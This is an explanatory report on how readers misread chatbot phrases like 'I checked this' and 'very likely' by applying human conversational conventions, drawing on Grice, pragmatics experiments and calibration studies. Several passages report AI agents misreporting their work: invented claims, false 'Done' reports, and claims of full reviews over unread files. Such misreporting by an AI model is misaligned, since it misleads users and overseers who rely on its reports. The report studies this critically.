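# How people misread AI answers by assuming that language models follow human conventions

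## What readers assume about a speaker, and how a language model produces its words

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer in ordinary prose, and people tend to read it as they would read a message from a colleague. They take "I checked this" as a sign that a check took place, "I'll have it tomorrow" as a promise, and a citation as a sign that someone opened the source. These readings rely on conventions, which are shared expectations about what certain words signal. The conventions mostly hold among people, because someone who writes these words has usually done the checking or reading, or intends to do the work. A language model can produce the same words without any checking, reading or intention. Sometimes the check did take place, though,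 so a reader can't trust every such phrase or ignore them all.

### From words to meaning

The standard account of how listeners interpret each other comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Conversation, Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued, is normally a joint effort, and people expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and sorted its demands under four headings:

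- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners use these maxims as premises. In Grice's best-known example, a driver standing beside his car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or has petrol. But his remark would be beside the point if he thought the garage was shut, and the driver has no reason to think he is being unhelpful. So the passer-by must think that the garage is open, or at least that it may be, and he can expect the driver to work this out. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature, meaning something a listener infers beyond the literal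 words by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out, the speaker can cancel the implicature by adding that he doesn't know whether the garage is open.

Listeners draw inferences from vagueness in the same way. Suppose someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". This is too vague to help with the planning, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and won't guess. If the speaker names the town, the listener infers that he has grounds for naming it, and a chatbot's exact date or page number invites the same inference.

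Grice's "dull" answer to why listeners should rely on these conventions was that people do in fact follow them. They learn to do so in childhood, and it would take effort to stop, since telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. For a language model, this difference in effort largely disappears, because producing "I checked this" takes about the same computation whether or not the model checked anything first.

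Listeners also rely on common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take each other to know. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in his entry on the subject for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to be there and also believe that the other expects to be there. Some common ground comes from shared experience, such as that morning's agreement, and a phrase like "as we discussed" depends on it. Some comes from belonging to the same community, as when two pediatricians assume they share a professional vocabulary. Clark notes that chatbots have no hometowns, degrees or colleagues, which limits the common ground a person can build with them.

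### What a speaker takes on

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) argues that a speaker who asserts something presents a claim as true, becomes open to criticism if it is false, and accepts a duty to answer challenges. If someone says flatly that Luca kissed Mara and is asked "Do you really know that?", they have to back the claim up or withdraw it, whereas someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" can dismiss the question. Speakers who make false claims also lose standing as informants, and Marsili gives such penalties a central role in keeping assertion useful. Ordinary people seem to apply a similar standard. In experiments by the philosopher Kneer, reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, participants judged that a hunch is not enough to justify asserting something.

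A promise also creates an obligation to a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes David Owens's example that once you have promised me a lift home, I have the right to require it of you. A promise made without the intention to keep it is insincere. So when a colleague writes "I'll have it tomorrow", the reader learns something about the colleague's plans and also gains the right to hold the colleague to them.

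### How a model produces an answer

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how developers build a chatbot in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue: books, news articles, code, forum threads. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

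P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

This formula does not include truth, but truth matters indirectly because knowledge makes prediction easier. Marks and colleagues point out, for example, that a model needs some grasp of how multiplication works to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly.

To turn the predictor into a chatbot, developers lay out the conversation as a script with two parts, the user and a character called the Assistant, and have the model continue the Assistant's part. After the initial training on large text collections, they shape that character through post-training, in which they reinforce the answers that they or their raters prefer and discourage the rest.

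Raters' preferences are an imperfect measure of accuracy. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the training of LaMDA, an early Google model. Human raters often gave negative feedback to replies such as "I don't know" when the question was "What is your favorite island in the world?" A program has no favorite island, so the raters were marking down an accurate answer because it didn't sound human.

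Ratings penalize false statements that the rater notices, somewhat like the social costs that keep people honest. But a rater who reads "I checked this" may be unable to tell whether the model checked anything. Browning and LeCun, in an essay on the early Bing and Bard chatbots, observed that such systems loosely conform to human norms but are not bound by them. Models have become far more reliable since then, but a user's displeasure can still affect a model only through later training.

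When a language model finishes an answer, it stops working on the user's request until the next message arrives, unless the product around it arranges otherwise, as many do. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models lists web browsing, a Python interpreter, memory and automations among their tools. "I'll look at this again tomorrow" may therefore be true in an app that schedules tasks and false in another app running the same model. The model also works from the text it is given, which doesn't include an earlier conversation unless the product stored it and adds it to the text.

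A model also has no guaranteed access to its own workings. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents (models that act through tools, for example by running code or sending email), cites earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process behind its answer. The same problem affects confessions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a session in which the model Fable 5 made three unsupported claims about a research project, in the same tone as the accurate figures beside them. After the paper's author challenged inconsistencies in the model's account and checked the source documents, the model said the statements were "invented to sound complete". The documents could show that the claims were wrong, but they could not confirm this motive, which the model had generated like the rest of its text.

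### Why the human phrases survive

People often write "I checked", "if I remember rightly" and "I'll get back to you", so a model that predicts human writing well will produce these phrases too. But the training text mostly contains the words "I checked", with little trace of the checking itself. A model can therefore learn which requests the phrase usually follows and what tone goes with it, without learning to produce it only after a check.

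Marks and colleagues collect some cases in which a model's words show their human origin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model managing a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, and that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Readers are unlikely to believe the claim about the blazer, but a model can produce "I checked the figures" in the same way, and nothing in the wording would reveal this.

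The difference between the blazer and the sugar is a rough guide to which statements are likely to mislead readers. The explanation of the craving can be good, because what people wrote about sugar stays true when a model repeats it. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) makes the related point that an AI assistant's "It's raining" is true if it is raining in London, and false otherwise. But a statement about the speaker, such as "I looked out of the window", was true of the person who first wrote it and may be false of anything that copies the pattern. Models get facts about the world wrong too, but readers can at least check those.

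Training can restore the link, or part of it. When an agent runs a test, the result enters the text from which it generates its report, and developers can reward reports that match the record, though the match is often only partial. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared code repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, because the request it was meant to update followed a different copy of the code. The agent had taken the steps, but "Done" falsely implied that the work had arrived where it was needed.

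Marks and colleagues draw a more encouraging lesson from the Assistant's human origins. They recommend reasoning about it much as one would about a person, because its character traits predict much of its behavior. That may well be true of its manners and habits of argument, but it is weaker support for believing that the Assistant did something the reader could not see.

### How far a phrase should move a reader

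Whether a phrase is informative in a given model is a question of frequencies. Call any feature of an answer from which a reader infers something a cue. Its likelihood ratio is how much more often the cue appears when the thing inferred is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the update:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In this invented example, a colleague adds "I checked this" to 45% of his right answers and 5% of his wrong ones, a ratio of 9. A model adds it to 60% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 1.2.

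| Source of "I checked this" | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 9 | 90% | 97% |
| Model | 1.2 | 55% | 83% |

Starting from even odds, the colleague's phrase raises the odds that the answer is right from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. The model's phrase raises them only to 1.2:1, or about 55%. A reader who is 90% sure of the model's answer has applied the human ratio to the model, which is what we mean by a misreading. The last column shows why misreadings can go unnoticed. If the model is right 80% of the time anyway, trusting it usually turns out well, and readers credit the phrase instead of the model's general accuracy.

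Cues also occur together. Three independent cues with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 27. But if a confident tone, a tidy layout and the phrase "I checked this" all belong to one house style and always appear together, their combined ratio is only 3, and a reader who counts them separately overestimates the evidence.

Real measurements are starting to appear. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with a set of required files and found that they left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs were misleading: the agent either claimed a full review or left the gap unmentioned. Those numbers put a ceiling on what a report with no stated gap can tell a reader. Even if every complete run ended in such a report, its likelihood ratio for "the agent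 opened every file" could be at most 1/0.59, about 1.7, for the model with the fewest misleading runs, and about 1.04 for the model with the most. Starting from the 32.1% of runs in which agents did open everything, a ratio of 1.7 raises the probability to only about 44%. (This is rough, since the 32.1% pools all the models.)

Many human conventions still apply to AI answers, because models learn from human text. A chatbot's "however" usually does introduce a contrast, and if asked where to get petrol, it will normally suggest places that sell it. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), larger models interpreted implicatures more as people do than smaller models did. Some of what models report about their own work is reliable too. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents to order, compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done.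 The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though with so few cases the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13%. A reader who has learned to discount everything an agent reports about itself, and so dismisses "I could not finish this part" as boilerplate, may ship the unfinished part.

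## Whether people read a chatbot as a cooperative speaker

A reader who takes a chatbot's "I checked this" as evidence that it checked is applying a rule learned from people to a machine. Researchers have claimed since the 1990s that people do this automatically. Newer experiments suggest that they do it only partly, and that the extent depends largely on what the reader has to infer.

### Two older demonstrations

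In *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, written in 1959, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (2019) asked how people decide what to treat as fact. He adopted the philosopher Felix Kaufmann's answer that a statement is a fact for someone who uses it as correct grounds for further inference and action. In an experiment from the same period, he showed that such a statement needs little support.

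He told ten undergraduates that they were trying out a new kind of counselling. Each student described a personal problem to a counsellor in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. The "counsellor" gave answers chosen in advance using a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student disconnected the intercom and recorded his thoughts about it.

The students took the answers as advice. When two answers conflicted, they assumed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had understood the question differently. When an answer was puzzling, they waited for later ones to clear it up. They took each answer as evidence of what the counsellor was thinking, and used that to interpret the next answer.

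A random "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1, since it is just as likely when the true answer is "no", so the students themselves supplied any guidance they found. They also believed that a person was answering, so the experiment shows what assuming a cooperative speaker can do, but not whether people make that assumption about a machine. A chatbot's answers are far from random, but a reader's feeling that an answer makes sense is still weak evidence that it is correct.

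People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person is the one asking, and Reeves and Nass (1996) reported that the same holds for computers. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues published the original experiment in 1994. A desktop computer presented Stanford students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the session on that same computer and others on an identical one in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The program called itself "this computer", never "I", and the students used computers every day.

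There were only ten students in each group, and a larger study did not reproduce the result. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 on both machines. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", the name of Nass's theory.) She attributes the change mainly to novelty, since a computer that commented on its own performance was strange in the early 1990s and is ordinary now. She also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume computers share data. The averages fit that idea fairly well. The rating on the same computer barely changed between the two studies, while the rating on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. But the samples come from different continents and are almost thirty years apart, so this comparison can't settle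 the matter.

*One size fits all?* reports that participants were also less considerate towards robots than people are towards other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

### What people infer from a chatbot's message

The misreadings in this report depend on whether people draw the same inferences from a machine's words as from a person's. Politeness toward a computer doesn't show that they do, because someone can be polite to it without believing what it says.

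Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, used a guessing game to test whether people read a chatbot as a cooperative speaker. They told 40 native English speakers that ChatGPT was sending them messages, each of which pointed to one of three objects on a screen. The players knew that the sender could choose from only four messages: "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle".

Suppose the screen shows a red square, a red circle and a green triangle, and the message is "red". Taken literally, it fits both the square and the circle. But a sender who meant the circle could have removed all doubt by sending "circle", while "square" was not on the list. So a player who assumes that the sender is trying to help will conclude that "red" means the square. This is an implicature of the kind Grice described.

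Players divided 100 points among the objects to show how likely each one was to be the one the sender meant. Someone who took "red" literally would give the square about 50 points, and someone fully convinced by the inference would give it 100. Mayn and Demberg had run the same game with other participants, telling some that the sender was an adult and others that it was a four-year-old.

| Supposed sender | Average points for the implied object | Players who explained the inference | Players whose explanation indicated a guess |
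|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Four-year-old | 56.8 | 6 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

Messages from "ChatGPT" moved the average about half as far from 50 as messages from an adult did. The average mixes people who saw the inference with people who split their points evenly, so it doesn't show that a typical player half-trusted ChatGPT. Part of the shortfall is also due to the difficulty of the game rather than to the sender being a machine, since fewer than half of the players explained the inference even with an adult sender.

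After the game, the experimenters explained the reasoning and asked players how likely it was that ChatGPT could do it. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most players who answered 5 had put few points on the implied object during the game. Some may have understood the trick only after hearing the explanation. Mayn and colleagues also suggest that players thought ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message but didn't expect that it would, or that they were less inclined to work out what a machine meant. They cite an experiment by Peña and colleagues in which people took a computer's viewpoint into account less than a human's, until the experimenters described the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal. Companies present their chatbots as helpful assistants, so people may read them more cooperatively in everyday use than they did in the game.

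To recognize irony, a reader has to decide that a remark is false on purpose. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 Mandarin speakers read short written exchanges. In one, a person writes "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The experimenters told 30 participants that the replies came from another person and 29 that they came from an AI companion. Both groups read the same replies, all written by the experimenters.

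Participants later classified the replies that didn't fit what came before. Each had seen 40 ironic exchanges, and the percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts. Those who believed a person had written the replies judged about 70% of them ironic, compared with 55% for the AI. Participants attributed about 15% of the person's replies to a misunderstanding, compared with 39% of the AI's. Among replies judged ironic, the supposed source made no clear difference to whether participants found them sarcastic or humorous.

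The experimenters also recorded electrical activity from the participants' scalps as they read the key adjective. They looked at the P200, a positive shift in voltage about 200 milliseconds after a word appears, which researchers associate with noticing early that the word doesn't fit. They also looked at the P600, measured here between 450 and 900 milliseconds, which researchers associate with replacing the literal meaning with the intended one. Ironic replies produced larger responses than literal ones in both groups, but the difference was smaller for the AI. For the P200, it was 0.21 microvolts for the AI and 0.50 for the person, and for the P600, it was 0.35 for the AI and 0.62 for the person. Rao and colleagues conclude that people attribute intentions to an AI, but less readily than to a person.

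The brain recordings are weaker support for this than they appear. Within the AI group, people who rated AI as more sincere or trustworthy had smaller P600 effects, which the paper interprets as easier understanding. The paper therefore takes a small effect to mean less attributed intention in one comparison and easier understanding in the other. The statistical model also treats readings from 62 electrodes as separate data points and doesn't let the effect of irony vary from person to person, which probably makes the results look more certain than data from 59 people can justify.

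The classifications are easier to interpret, but "misunderstanding" is an ambiguous choice. People misunderstand each other too, so a participant who chose it may still have seen the AI as a speaker, but one who got the point wrong. The participants also knew nothing about this AI except that the laboratory had built it, so when it praised a day of fried chicken as healthy, they could reasonably guess that it had made a mistake.

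Readers also seem to expect less of language models in some respects and more in others. In an earlier experiment that Rao and colleagues describe, people showed weaker brain responses to nonsensical content and stronger ones to grammatical errors when they believed a language model had written the text. The team interprets this to mean that people expect a model to get facts wrong and grammar right.

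People can expect too much of a chatbot as a listener. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 students scenarios that used ChatGPT's voice mode. In one, a student called Hannah asks a chatbot how long the cafeteria will be open and hears that she has another 30 minutes. She arrives ten minutes later, finds the doors locked, and tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." She says this in a neutral tone, and the chatbot has no way of knowing about the locked doors. Participants still tended to expect it to detect the sarcasm and respond accordingly.

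People make the same error with each other, as when the writer of a sarcastic email assumes the tone is obvious. The study had no group that judged a human listener, so it can't show whether the error is larger or smaller with a chatbot than with a person. About two-thirds of the students had extensive experience with chatbots, so familiarity evidently doesn't prevent the error.

### A partner one minute and a tool the next

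In records of real conversations, the linguist Ryan Ka Yau Lai found that users move back and forth between treating a chatbot as more and less human, which helps explain why a single figure for "how human" people find it would be misleading. Pope describes one of Lai's examples in *Why ChatGPT still can't hold a conversation*. A user opens with "Hey" and makes a request. After the response, the user sends almost the same prompt with one word changed, as if adjusting a dial. When that result needs correcting, the user drops the greeting and simply orders a revision.

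In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025), 32 Hungarian university students chatted in English with BlenderBot, a chatbot made by Meta, on three consecutive days. Of the 96 conversations, 90 began with a greeting, but 68 ended without a goodbye. The set-up encouraged both, since the instructions asked students to introduce themselves and the only way to leave was to type a command. Even so, students often left abruptly after the bot contradicted itself or missed the point, and were more likely to say a proper goodbye when its replies had been coherent.

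In one exchange, a student asked whether the cat had got the bot's tongue. The bot replied that this was exactly what had happened and that it was angry with its cat. The student took this for a joke and wrote, "Okay, that was a good one." But the bot went on complaining about the cat, and the student soon left. Like Garfinkel's students, this student had found a sensible intention behind a strange answer, but here the bot's next few lines exposed the mistake. Today's chatbots are far more capable than BlenderBot and would rarely fail so visibly, so their readers have fewer reasons to drop the assumption that someone is making a point.

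People can treat a chatbot as a tool in some ways and still rely on it to share the common ground a human would. In *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected transcripts from people with no special expertise and found that they often seemed to expect the system to have shared knowledge that it lacked. They also struggled to work out what it could do. A user who gives a chatbot brisk orders may still assume that it knows about something it has never had access to, and may keep assuming this because nothing in the conversation tests it.

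### The dispute over whether a chatbot means anything

The linguist Emily Bender is the best-known critic of the assumption that there is a speaker behind a chatbot's words. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and that its apparent coherence comes from the reader. People can't easily avoid interpreting fluent language as someone's attempt to tell them something. Okada, whose thesis Bender supervised, draws on that paper to argue that a language model can't take part in a joint activity or have common ground, and that harm can follow when it appears to.

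Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated part of this argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually takes the place of one islander. The other islander finds its small talk sensible, but on Bender and Koller's account she supplies the meaning herself, because the octopus has never encountered the things the words refer to. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

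Current models handle requests like the islander's well, and many also learn from images, so the story's prediction of failure has held up poorly. Its claim that the reader supplies the meaning is harder to test, because a critic can always credit the reader with making sense of a good answer.

Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, takes no side on the octopus thought experiment but reaches a sceptical conclusion for other reasons. Grice held that a speaker means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce a belief in the listener, partly through the listener's recognizing that intention. Piwek finds it too convenient to settle the question by saying that chatbots have no intentions, since post-training arguably gives a model something like goals, such as following instructions, and a user's prompt may add others.

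Piwek instead asks whether a chatbot takes part in what the philosopher Robert Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker in this game has to answer challenges, as in Marsili's account of assertion, and is also committed to what follows from an assertion. Piwek tested this in 2024 by disputing chatbots' answers to a multiplication of two large numbers. Gemini always conceded, even when the user was plainly wrong. GPT-4o offered to recompute after every challenge. Piwek considers both responses appropriate for a machine, but neither resembles how a speaker behaves who cares how others judge what they say. He uses the term "chatbot conceit" for the practice of presenting automatic text generation as dialogue so that it looks like speaking.

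The two models Piwek tested are now old, and a newer one might defend a correct product. It is unclear how much that would change his view, because his standard is that a speaker cares about being assessed, and a model could learn to defend its answers without caring about that.

In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly sees nothing in a chatbot's design that would justify crediting it with beliefs or intentions, yet chatbots hold capable conversations. He leaves this problem unresolved. Grice's account of implicature requires both speaker and listener to have beliefs. Asked about a film, Connolly told a chatbot that he was delighted when the credits started rolling, and its reply showed that it had registered his dislike. If the chatbot has no beliefs, then strictly speaking Connolly did not implicate anything, even though he has beliefs himself and the hint worked.

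Connolly considers three ways out:

- Chatbots may have states that do the job of beliefs and intentions, even if those states differ from human ones.
- The conversation may be partly a fiction. Fintan Mallory argues that users knowingly respond as if the chatbot's words had meaning, much as people play along in a game of make-believe.
- Speaking may require less than intentions. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel propose that a machine could perform some speech acts by having objectives, which don't require it to be conscious.

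He has doubts about the harsher view that chatbot text is meaningless. Suppose a novelist writes the first chapter of a book, has a chatbot write the next two from her plot notes, and repeats this pattern to the end. If the chatbot's text means nothing, a reader who doesn't know how she worked switches between real meaning and the illusion of it without noticing. Bender's side could accept this and say the reader supplies the meaning of the generated chapters. But the novelist chose the plot and kept the text, so her intentions may also account for some of that meaning.

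Readers can decide how far to trust a chatbot's "I checked this" without settling this dispute. Piwek recalls Grice's distinction between what speakers mean and what natural signs mean, as when smoke means fire. Smoke has no intentions, but it is informative because it usually comes with fire. A chatbot's phrase can be informative in the same way if it appears much more often when the chatbot has checked than when it hasn't. So a reader can agree with Bender that no speaker is present and still rely on the phrase where its track record is good. Showing that a chatbot has intentions wouldn't show that its reports are accurate, since people also make false reports.

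### How far the premise holds

People apply human conventions to chatbots, but less fully than to other people. The guessing game and the irony experiment both show this, and in the transcripts the same person applies the conventions in one message and not in the next. The 1990s claim that everyone always responds socially to computers, and does so automatically, no longer looks right.

Both experiments tested inferences that go beyond the literal words, and both found that people are less likely to draw them when the source is an AI. This tendency doesn't protect readers from a false statement such as "I checked this", which misleads them even if they take it literally. Someone who reads "red" literally in the guessing game is left unsure which object it refers to, but someone who reads "I checked this" literally believes that a check took place.

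Participants in the irony experiment could also spot the contradiction, because it's common knowledge that a day of fried chicken isn't healthy. They attributed more than a third of the AI's replies to a misunderstanding. But when an AI falsely says it checked something, there is usually nothing alongside the claim to contradict it. None of these experiments tested such claims, so they can't show how often readers would believe them.

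## "Very likely": probability words that mean something else in a model's answer

People who read "very likely" in an answer tend to take it as a probability of about 85%. This can mislead them because the model may use the phrase for a different probability, or use it for the same one but be right much less often than that. Similarly, a weather forecaster might define "likely" as 80% and then see rain on only four in ten of the days when he says it's likely. It's easy to confuse definitions with track records, and studies of language models have sometimes found that the two support opposite conclusions.

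People don't agree on what these words mean either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They take it to mean a higher probability when the subject is deafness than when it is insomnia, even if both are equally common. Speakers also hedge out of politeness, especially to someone of higher status. Listeners use what they know about the speaker and the situation to narrow down the meaning.

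### The number a model gives for a word

The simplest way to find out what probability a model attaches to a phrase is to ask it. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 probability phrases into short scenarios and had several models estimate the probability each phrase conveyed. They compared the estimates with those of 123 people from an earlier survey. GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17 phrases. The median difference was 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "probable", but zero for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The older GPT-3.5's estimates were closer to people's overall.

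*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), which discusses the version of the study published in *npj Complexity*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a human reader assumes about 65%. In this example, the reader underestimates the probability the model's "likely" stands for.

When the study's scenarios were about a "he" or a "she", the GPT models' estimates clustered more closely, and for some phrases they were identical every time. The 2024 version of the paper found that the presence of a gendered pronoun mattered, with almost no difference between "he" and "she". Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, the university's own account, agrees, but Kejriwal's article describes the effect as happening when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". The researchers suspect that sentences with gendered subjects are more formulaic in the training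 text.

Newer models interpret probability words more like people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 human studies. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost exactly the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other words somewhat higher than people do. The gap was biggest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

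Pairs of opposites show how large the shift is. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, their numbers would add up to 100. People's add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models' numbers are about 5 points higher per word. Petridis and colleagues point out that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" may picture a smaller risk than the model assigns to "unlikely". They also found signs that the shift is larger for negative words than for positive ones, but they treat this as only suggestive.

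The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four of the smaller models did worse than they would have by always answering 50, which gives an average error of about 25 points. Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models more consistent but didn't bring their answers closer to people's.

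All of this concerns definitions that models give on request, and a model that equates "unlikely" with 20% may not write "unlikely" when the evidence points to 20%. Tang and colleagues tested this link with GPT-4. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked how likely it was that another specimen would be below 99. The choices ran from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than chance on questions like this, but it often chose the same word across questions that called for increasing confidence. Even a model that always chose the right word for the data it was given could misjudge how often its own answers are correct.

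### How often the marked answers are right

To measure a phrase's track record, researchers have to collect answers that contain it and check them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, did this with a method called VOCAL. They first built a table of what people mean by 115 phrases, which they call markers, taken from four publications in psychology and decision science. Each marker has a value between 0 and 1 based on an average of 336 human ratings. "Tossup" has a value of 0.50, "likely" 0.655 and "very likely" 0.853.

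The researchers then had models answer benchmark questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge. The prompt included the phrases, with instructions to work some of them naturally into the answer and list the ones used. The researchers scored each answer by averaging the values people had assigned to its phrases.

If the model uses these words roughly as people do, right answers should tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. With the human table, the AUROC was above 0.5 in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set in the initial test. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, at 0.41, which means its wrong answers tended to be worded slightly more confidently than its right ones.

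VOCAL replaces the human values with values fitted to the model's own record. Each phrase gets an adjustable score *c*, and an answer's score *s* is the average over its phrases. The computer then adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible:

penalty = −log(*s*) if the answer is right, −log(1 − *s*) if it is wrong

Suppose 100 answers each contain "very likely" and no other marker, and 36 of them are right. The total penalty is −36 log(*c*) − 64 log(1 − *c*), which is smallest at *c* = 0.36, so the fitted score equals the share of right answers. In practice, answers often contain several phrases, so the fit has to estimate how much each one contributes. A further term in the formula pulls similar phrases towards similar scores, because some phrases are too rare to give stable results on their own.

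For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, some of the results were:

| Phrase | Human value | Fitted score for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

If the fitted scores are shares of right answers, a reader who sees 100 answers marked "very likely" expects about 85 to be right, but only about 36 are. For a model that is right 80% of the time overall, the phrase would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.14, making it strong evidence that the answer is wrong.

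But the scores are probably not shares of right answers. A score of 0.000 for "likely" would mean that the model was never right when it used the word, which is hard to believe. And all 23 scores listed for GPT-4o on these questions are whole multiples of 1/31, to three decimal places. "Very likely" is 11/31 and "almost certain" is 21/31. Real success rates would have different denominators, because the phrases don't all occur equally often. We would expect this pattern if someone had rescaled a small set of fitted values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The paper describes such rescaling in its calibration test, though not for this table. If that happened here, 0.355 only means that "very likely" falls about a third of the way from the lowest-scoring phrase to the highest, and the figure of 36 right answers in 100 has no basis.

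The paper's test of calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, supports the same conclusion. On three question sets, GPT-4o's stretched scores missed its accuracy by 13 points on average. A standard correction, which uses checked answers to determine how to convert scores into probabilities, reduced the gap to 3 points.

The order of the phrases isn't reliable either. "Because" and "can" have the same score as "very likely", though neither indicates much about confidence. With 300 training questions from each set, many phrases can have appeared only a few times. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "highly probable" scored 1.000 and "highly likely" 0.008, a distinction readers probably couldn't use. The mathematical term meant to steady the scores of rare phrases compares their spelling rather than their meaning. If it counts shared runs of three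 letters, "likely" is more similar to "unlikely" than to "very likely".

The set-up also differs from ordinary use, where a chatbot normally hedges without being told to. A model that has to include uncertainty phrases from a list may add them even where they don't reflect its uncertainty. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

VOCAL gives good evidence that a model's hedges, taken together, contain some information about whether it is right. On the science questions, the fitted scores reached an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for two standard methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. On the grade-school mathematics, fitting raised the AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6. Scores fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others. A company could use these scores to flag doubtful answers, but they don't help much with a single "very likely".

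The AUROC measures discrimination, or how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A phrase can be well calibrated and have no discrimination. If a model marks every answer "very likely" and 85% of them are right, the phrase matches its human meaning almost perfectly, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so the reader can't use it to decide which answers to doubt.

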